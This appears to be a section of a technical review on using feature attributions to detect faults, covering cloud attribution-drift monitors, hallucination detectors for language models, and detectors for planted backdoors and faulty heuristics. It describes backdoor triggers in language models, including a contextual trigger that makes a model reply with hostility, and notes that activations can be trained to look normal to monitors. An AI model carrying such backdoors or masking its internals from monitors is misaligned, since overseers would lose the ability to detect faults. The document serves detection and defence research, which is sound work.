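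Smaller changes can go unnoticed. If SAT score and grades swapped places, the NDCG would be 0.93, which would trigger no alert even though a different feature now mattered most. Because live attributions affect the NDCG only through their order, SAT score's attribution could also fall from 0.70 to 0.51 without changing the result. The alert also does not identify the feature responsible, since AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* describes one combined score for each class.

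| Provider | Comparison | Baseline | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | NDCG of feature rankings | Training data | Below 0.90 |
| Microsoft | NDCG of feature rankings | Training data | Set by the user |
| Google Cloud | Change in each feature's attribution | Training data or earlier live data | Set for each feature |

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* labels its attribution signal a preview and does not recommend it for production use. It also advises choosing thresholds with people who know the model, to avoid alert fatigue. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* gives a default threshold of 0.3, but describes it as a distance between input distributions, so it may not apply to attributions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes the newer version of the service, which is also a preview and compares SHAP values for tabular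 models.

AWS closed its monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements and lists attribution drift among their functions, but gives instructions only for monitoring data quality, model quality and bias.

### Do alarms precede a loss of accuracy?

In at least one case, an attribution alert coincided with a serious fault. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) reports that an alert at Google in October 2019 showed a sudden drop in the importance of one feature in a recommendation model. An infrastructure change had left the feature missing for many examples, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. After engineers retrained the model, two other features gained importance and accuracy recovered. This is a provider's account of one success, and it does not report how many other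 alerts were false alarms.

The closest independent evidence comes from Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on five datasets and, in most runs, added noise to the test inputs. In two runs, they instead trained on household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared the rankings of the most important features, by average SHAP score, before and after the shift.

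Their published results allow a rough count of useful and useless alarms. In 11 of the 22 runs, the model's AUROC fell by at least two percentage points, which counts as a loss here. The table shows the results if any change in the top features or their order raised an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Alarms in the 11 runs with a loss | Alarms in the 11 runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the top three features | 6 | 3 |
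| Change in the top five | 9 | 4 |
| Change in the top ten | 11 | 8 |

The rankings gave some indication of losses, but catching every loss meant also flagging most of the harmless runs. The top three features did not change in the run with the largest fall, from 96% to 84%. The two-point cut-off is arbitrary, several runs share a dataset, and Zafar and colleagues tuned some of the noise to cause damage. Every run also involved a shift, so the counts do not measure how often ordinary batches would cause alarms.

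Zafar and colleagues propose raising an alarm if any of several signals changes, including attributions, inputs and the model's confidence. This combined rule flagged all 22 runs, even one whose AUROC had not changed. They acknowledge that the rule risks alert fatigue and that they did not test for false alarms.

Average accuracy can also hide harm to particular people. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a strong shift in age and race raised the false positive rate for the protected group from 38% to 70%. Accuracy for that group fell by only four points, and the SHAP rankings stayed largely the same.

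### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Taly and Sato give a small example of a model that fails without any change in its attributions. The right answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, but the model copies the first feature. In training, the second feature is always 0, so this shortcut always works. If the second feature is always 1 in live data, every answer is wrong. The model ignores the second feature, so that feature's attribution stays at zero, and the first feature's attributions are the same as before.

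The idealised watermark model, which predicts "cat" whenever it finds a watermark, shows how the size of an explanation shift relates to accuracy. Suppose half the training pictures are cats, all with watermarks, and the other half are dogs, all without. The table gives the highest AUROC a detector could reach in five situations.

| Live pictures | Model's accuracy | AUROC of explanation shift |
|---|---|---|
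| Same as in training | 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% cats, all with watermarks | 100% | 0.70 |
| Half cats, but only half of them with watermarks | 75% | 0.63 |
| Half cats, no watermarks | 50% | 0.75 |
| Half cats, watermarks on a random half of all pictures | 50% | 0.50 |

Monitoring attributions raises no alarm while the shortcut holds, so the operator learns nothing about the model's dependence on it. A change in how often watermarks appear can raise an alarm, as it might for the animal shelter. But a busy season for cat portraits causes a larger shift than losing half the watermarks, so any threshold that flags the loss would also flag the harmless change. If watermarks are placed at random, the attributions stay exactly the same, although the model is now guessing. Monitoring the model's answers would give the same five values, because both answers and attributions depend only on the watermark.

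The detector has more information if the model also uses the animal's shape. In the earlier example with both features, the two conflict in 23% of pictures before the shift and 50% after it, so a flexible detector could reach an AUROC of 0.64. The 2023 version of explanation shift uses a linear detector, which would stay at 0.50 because each feature's average attribution is unchanged. Monitoring the model's confidence would detect this shift just as well as the flexible detector.

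Google Cloud lists several common causes of attribution drift, including seasonal changes in users, changes in how a system records data, and updates to another model that supplies a feature. An alarm does not show which of these caused it, so someone has to investigate.

### How many alarms are right

As with warnings on single inputs, most alarms can be false if faults are rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 batches of data, and the model has become seriously less accurate on 2% of them. If the monitor flags 80% of the faulty batches and 10% of the others, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

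| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty batches | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound batches | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% with no loss of sensitivity. Requiring a second signal to agree would help if the two signals' errors were independent, but a seasonal change in customers could easily affect inputs, predictions and attributions together.

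Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of input monitoring and found that the population stability index, a widely used measure, often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. A standard correction for repeated testing greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes. Attribution monitors face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed changes.

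*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy. The method uses disagreement between models instead of attributions, and the paper reports few false alarms under harmless shifts. But disagreement can miss a shortcut that all the models share.

An operator who can obtain a few labels could use alarms to decide which batches to check. Twenty labelled photographs from each flagged batch would usually be enough to distinguish a busy season for cats, when the model makes no mistakes, from the shelter's pictures, where it is wrong half the time. The operator should also label some photographs from batches that raised no alarm, because randomly placed watermarks would never raise one.

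## Attribution signals in large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token has its own attribution map, which scores every token in the prompt and in the answer so far. A 500-token answer to a 100-token prompt therefore has about 175,000 scores. Computing the entropy of one map is no harder than for an image, but an auditor first has to decide which maps to use and how to combine them.

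### What changes when tokens replace pixels

Researchers usually resize the images in a dataset to the same size, but prompts vary in length, and length affects the entropy of an attribution map. Suppose one token holds half the total score and the others share the rest equally. In a 10-token prompt, the entropy is 1.79 before normalization and 0.78 after. In a 1,000-token prompt, it is 4.15 before and 0.60 after. The longer prompt's map seems more scattered by raw entropy but more concentrated by normalized entropy, although the highest-scoring token has the same share in both prompts.

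Shortcuts in text are hard to find by clustering or averaging attribution maps when they have no fixed position. For example, a model that treats two sentences as equivalent because they share many words relies on different words in different positions for each input.

Text has an advantage over images because it is already divided into regions. Software can identify which tokens belong to the user's question, a retrieved document or the model's own answer, and measure how much attribution falls on each without anyone drawing a mask.

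Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought), and a mistake in one step can affect every later step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides this reasoning into units and estimates how strongly the probability of each unit depends on each earlier one. In tests on four reasoning models, the first and last steps had special influence. The paper leaves the question of whether this pattern differs between right and wrong answers to future work.

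Limited access to a model also makes attribution harder. Gradients and internal activations are available to the model's developer and to anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model get only its output text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They can use occlusion, which deletes a word and runs the model again, but this takes a new query for every word. They can also ask the model which inputs mattered, but the kidney-injury study showed that the inputs it lists may have little to do with its answer.

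### Do wrong answers have scattered attribution?

The idea that scattered attribution signals an error comes partly from machine translation. Translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text unrelated to the original sentence. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) studied a Romanian–English model trained on noisy data. They treated 567 translations with very low human quality ratings as hallucinations and 3,134 with very high ratings as correct. They used Integrated Gradients to score the words in each Romanian sentence.

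The average entropy of these scores was 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group. If both groups were normally distributed, entropy would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.71. However, Tang and colleagues did not normalize these entropies or compare sentences of equal length. If longer sentences are harder to translate, length could account for some of the difference.

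They also fine-tuned the model with a penalty on this entropy. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text, was 38.3 with the penalty and 28.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On the sentences with the worst original translations, it was 24.5 instead of 10.7. This is better evidence than a difference in averages that scattered attribution is connected to the fault. But a model trained this way may have low entropy even when it is wrong, so the statistic could become less useful as a warning.

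Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, applied the idea to general language models. They expected attribution to concentrate on the word "Germany" when a model correctly names the capital of Germany, and to spread over the whole question when a model makes up an answer. They tested two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, with between 6.7 and 40 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, a general trivia collection, and from three sets on capitals, company founders and places of birth. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer, which matched human judgement in 98 of 100 cases.

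The results did not support the hypothesis. Hallucinated answers had slightly higher attribution entropy on TriviaQA, but lower entropy on average on the other three sets. The differences were small, and entropy depended more on the question set than on the model. Flagging high-entropy answers as hallucinations would therefore have worked slightly better than chance on trivia and worse than chance on the narrower topics.

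Snyder and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled answers, using the full list of attribution scores or one of three other signals. They did not report an AUROC for attribution entropy itself. The table gives the classifiers' lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Questions | Attribution scores | Output probabilities | Attention | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.48–0.62 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.64–0.74 |
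| Capitals | 0.34–0.68 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Founders | 0.40–0.57 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Places of birth | 0.42–0.51 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.71–0.80 |

Attribution was the weakest signal, but this evidence is not enough to dismiss it, for two reasons. First, an AUROC of 0.34 on about 2,000 test questions is too far below 0.5 to be chance. A classifier tested on the same kind of questions it was trained on should not rank answers the wrong way round, so its training probably failed. Second, the scores explained only the first token of each answer, which was a line break 96% of the time, so they mostly described why the model began a new line rather than why it chose "Berlin". However, Snyder and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they combined all the tokens in preliminary experiments, and the other three signals also came from the first token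 and still worked better.

### Answers that ignore the documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The answer can still contain claims that the documents do not support. The location of the attribution may be more informative here than its spread, because a claim taken from the documents should depend on them.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each token of the answer back to earlier tokens. The method divides the retrieved documents and the answer into short fragments and scores how strongly each answer fragment depends on every earlier fragment. In the paper's examples, hallucinated fragments depended more on what the model had just written and less on the documents.

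To turn this into a detector, they select the fragments that contributed most to each part of the answer. A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, takes these fragments and that part of the answer as input and classifies the part as hallucinated or not. The method flags the whole answer if too many parts are classified as hallucinated. The table compares the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with that of LRP4RAG, an earlier detector that uses the attribution scores less selectively.

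| Test data | Model that wrote the answers | LRP4RAG | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 7B | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RAGTruth | Llama 13B | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| Dolly-15k | Qwen2.5 3B | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Dolly-15k | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8% | 89.7% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues treat correct answers as the positive class, and 590 of the 989 answers from Llama 13B were correct, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 74.7%, close to LRP4RAG's result. Their comparisons with some other methods also mix two definitions of the positive class. SelfCheckGPT checks whether repeated answers agree, and its published precision and recall on the Llama 13B data are arithmetically possible only if hallucinations are the positive class.

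The results also do not show how much attribution itself contributes, because the small language model reads the text of the fragments. It did best with the 15 highest-scoring fragments for each part of the answer, and worse when a stricter rule kept only one or two. Part of its success may come from comparing the answer with plenty of relevant text.

### What the output alone can do

A detector based only on output probabilities is cheaper and can work on some closed models. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure it is. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average entropy $\bar h$ of an answer's tokens with the highest entropy $h_{\max}$:

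$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

Here $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of token entropies in a reference sample that are no higher than $z$. If an answer's average entropy exceeds 64% of the reference values and its maximum exceeds all of them, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is $\sqrt{0.64\times1}=0.8$. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The reference sample comes from answers labelled as correct or, in a version that needs no labels, from all the model's answers.

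Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, including GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models available only through an online service. Another language model judged which answers were wrong. The AUROC of the label-free version ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. For these two models, CES scored on average less than 0.01 higher than perplexity, a much older measure based on the average log-probability of the tokens.

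The reference sample and the test used the same answers. This matters less for the label-free version, which does not use information about which answers are wrong. CES still cannot detect errors that the model makes confidently, which a shortcut that always worked in training would tend to produce. It is also less reliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens.

None of these experiments tests whether attribution improves a detector that already uses output entropy. Snyder and colleagues combined all four of their signals in one classifier and found no improvement, although that classifier was also harder to train.

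### When too much attribution falls on one token

For backdoors, the suspicious pattern is attribution concentrated on the attacker's trigger, the opposite of the pattern Snyder and colleagues expected. If the trigger is a rare word such as "cf", that word should dominate the attribution map of any sentence that contains it.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, turn this into an alarm called X-GRAAD. For each token $k$, they compute the attention $A_k$ that it receives from the whole sentence, averaged over the network's attention heads and layers. They also compute the size $G_k$ of the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that token. The sentence's anomaly score is

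$$\psi(x)=\max_k\,(A_k-\bar A)\,\frac{G_k}{\bar G},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ are averages over the sentence. Each token distributes a total attention of 1, so $\bar A$ is always 1. If one token receives 4 units of attention and has a gradient five times the average, its score is $(4-1)\times5=15$. Taking the maximum over tokens means that the trigger can appear anywhere.

For two of the three networks, the alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores of clean sentences, so about 5% of clean sentences also raised an alarm. For the third, it was the 65th percentile. When a sentence's score exceeds the threshold, the method changes one or two characters in the most suspicious token and runs the model again.

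Das and colleagues tested three attacks on three text collections, using the small language models BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT as classifiers. After this correction, the attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of sentences with a trigger in 24 of the 27 combinations. In the worst case it succeeded on 20%, and accuracy on clean sentences was 82%, compared with 92% for a simpler defence that removes unlikely words.

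These attacks all used individual words as triggers. Other backdoors respond to a grammatical pattern or a writing style, so no single token has to stand out. Das and colleagues also did not test large models that generate text.

An auditor who used attribution entropy to detect both faults would have to flag high values for one and low values for the other. In a 20-token sentence with half the score on "cf" and the rest spread evenly, the normalized entropy is 0.72, compared with 1 for a completely even map. A test for scattered attribution would miss this sentence. Testing for concentrated attribution would catch it but, as with the watermark and the beak, might also flag a correct answer that depends mainly on the word "Germany".

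Clean data help with a backdoor because they lack the trigger, but they help less with a natural shortcut. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are positive and a sentiment classifier relies on his name, his name also appears in clean reviews, just as watermarks appeared in the 50 test images.

### Attribution inside the model

Instead of scoring the input tokens, an auditor can score the model's internal parts. One way is to replace an activation $a$ inside the network with another value $a'$, run the rest of the network and see how the output $f$ changes. Doing this separately for every part takes a great deal of computation. Attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient:

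$$\Delta f\approx(a'-a)^{\top}\,\nabla_a f .$$

For example, if an internal unit's activation is 3, its average activation is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, replacing the activation with the average should change the output by about $(1-3)\times0.5=-1$. One backward pass gives the gradients for every part of the network.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used these estimates to detect a faulty rule. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable heuristic when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The tasks included doing arithmetic, judging sentiment and answering questions about city populations.

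The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from trusted data, easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and saw no examples of the faulty heuristic during training. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each kind. In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Adding names made detection harder on most tasks.

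For the attribution features, they estimated how replacing each attention head's activation with its average would change the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They then used two measures of how unusual these estimates were. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average trusted example, adjusted for how the features normally vary together. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the AUROC averaged over tasks.

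| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution did about as well as plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama, but it provided somewhat different information. Across tasks and layers, the results of two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation detector and an attribution detector. Attribution was sometimes modestly better than chance where activations were no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common. Simply joining the two sets of features did not improve the average result.

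The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC over all detectors, including some that used neither kind of feature. A dash means the model had not properly learned to switch to the heuristic, so there was little to detect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
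| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | – |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector was reliable on every task and model. The science and population tasks were also unfair tests, because the right answer was nearly always "true" in the trusted data and nearly always "false" in the test data. This difference cannot explain the poor results on sentiment, where Mistral and Llama had both learned the heuristic.

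This experiment distinguishes detecting a shortcut from detecting an error more clearly than most. The faulty heuristic sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues reported results for those cases separately. On Mistral, the attribution detector with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 when the heuristic and the correct method agreed, and 0.840 when they disagreed, so it could identify prompts that called for the heuristic even when the answer was right. However, it may have responded partly to the type of name rather than to the heuristic.

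### Which trusted examples explain an answer?

Attribution can also connect one example to another. Bacha and George used a method on pictures of sheep that traces an answer to the training data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether a small set of trusted examples can account for the answer, which doesn't require the training data. They treat a weak connection as a warning.

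They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on each example. If a change damages the model's method for addition, all the questions that depend on that method should become harder together. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be trusted examples, $x$ the new input and $\hat y$ the model's own answer to it. The score is the average correlation between their losses $\ell$ as the weights $w$ vary:

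$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr).$$

A backdoor depends on parts of the network that ordinary examples do not use, so its loss should vary independently and the score should be low. The method needs no label for the new input because it uses the model's own answer.

Keenan and colleagues planted a simple trigger phrase in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared their method with four detectors based on activations. They measured performance only on prompts where the model responded as intended, whether the backdoor was active or inactive. Their method's AUROC was at least 0.999 for Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 for Llama. The other detectors did nearly as well once the backdoor was well established, and the best AUROC among them was about 0.97 on both models.

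The difference was larger for a trigger with no fixed wording. In this test, Gemma gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. This trigger is closer to a natural shortcut than a rare word is, because the model has to infer the feature from context. Detectors that do not depend on activations are also useful because developers can train a model to make its activations look normal.

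They also tried one of the tasks with Alice and Bob, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. The AUROC was 1.0, but this test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector could compare all the test prompts with one another. Some of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition, even with harder questions. Sentiment would be a better test, since those detectors did poorly on it.

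The method takes about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 for Llama on a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for an activation-based detector on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the cases it flags. The language tests used 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes in the weights, in addition to 313 trusted examples.

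Small mistakes in the trusted data do limited harm. In an experiment on image classifiers, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures. But a shortcut that the model used on nearly all the trusted examples would look normal.

### Wrong steps and attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how information flows from the prompt through the model's internal features to its output. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the shape of this graph can reveal a mistake in reasoning. Their method has four steps:

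1. Replace some layers of the model with transcoders, which are trained substitutes that represent the same computation with a small number of active, more interpretable features.
2. For each step of the model's reasoning, build a graph linking the input tokens, the active features and the output, and keep the parts that account for most of the influence on the output.
3. Summarise the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, how unevenly they influence the output and how densely they are connected.
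4. Train a classifier on these statistics, using reasoning steps labelled as right or wrong.

Several of the statistics resemble entropy and concentration, since they distinguish cases with a few decisive features from cases with many weak ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best method based on output probabilities and the better of two classifiers trained on the model's activations.

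| Reasoning task | Output probabilities | Activations | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.765 | 0.544 | 0.925 |
| Boolean expressions | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.759 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.626 | 0.560 | 0.702 |

This is the clearest case in which attribution inside a language model predicted errors better than simpler signals did. The classifier also used the probability and entropy of the output, but these were weak predictors on their own, so most of the improvement probably came from the graph. When the researchers changed individual features the analysis had identified, the model corrected some of its mistakes, which suggests that at least some of these features contributed to the errors.

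The method still needs steps labelled as correct or incorrect. A program checked the arithmetic and Boolean steps, and a larger language model judged the mathematics problems. The signs of an error differed greatly between tasks, so labels from one task may not help much on another. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and a threshold that caught 95% of them would also flag 79% of the correct steps, so only about one in 400 flagged steps would actually be wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

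*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses similar graphs to look for written reasoning that does not match the computation behind the answer. This problem is similar to relying on shortcuts, because a model could reach an answer through a shortcut and then write a plausible derivation for it.

Simple summary statistics may not be enough to predict failures in longer reasoning. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) represents the dependencies between written steps as a graph and trains a network on it to predict whether the final answer is right. This improved on an earlier tree-based method by up to 2.5%. But a classifier that used only simple graph statistics, such as density and the number of steps and links, did worse than one that used only the length of the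 reasoning. Any statistic of an attribution graph should therefore predict failures better than length does before anyone treats it as a warning.

### Shortcut reliance or a neighbouring fault?

The next table sorts these methods by the fault they detect and the information they need.

| Work | Fault | Information needed | Largest or best-known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | False answers | Labelled errors | Falcon 40B |
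| Hu and colleagues | Claims that the documents do not support | Labelled errors | Llama 13B |
| Villani and colleagues, without attribution | False answers | A sample of the model's answers | GPT-4.1 |
| Das and colleagues | Planted trigger words | Clean data | BERT |
| Johnston and colleagues | A faulty heuristic in some contexts | Trusted data | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Keenan and colleagues | Planted triggers and a faulty heuristic | Trusted data | Llama 3.1 8B |
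| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong reasoning steps | Labelled errors | Llama 3.1 8B |

Only the methods of Das et al., Johnston et al. and Keenan et al. test for a shortcut directly. In all three, the experimenters could supply examples on which the model did not use the shortcut. They could therefore detect a backdoor, or a switch between two rules, as a change in the model's behaviour. A model that always prefers the longer of two answers, because longer answers earned more reward in training, shows no such change.

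The other methods predict errors, which may not come from a shortcut. For example, a model can give the wrong birthplace because it never learned the right one.

None of the attribution methods in the table has been shown to work on a frontier model. The largest model in these attribution experiments was Falcon 40B. A classifier trained on its attribution scores was close to chance on three of the four sets of questions and slightly worse than chance on the fourth, which was about capitals. GPT-4.1 was a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it, but Villani and colleagues used only its output probabilities.

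The smaller experiments show no trend clear enough to extrapolate to larger models. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but two models are too few to attribute this to capability. Keenan and colleagues had similar success on the simple trigger with models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. A developer of a frontier model has the gradients, activations and computing power to repeat these tests with planted heuristics, while outside researchers can do so only on open-weight models.
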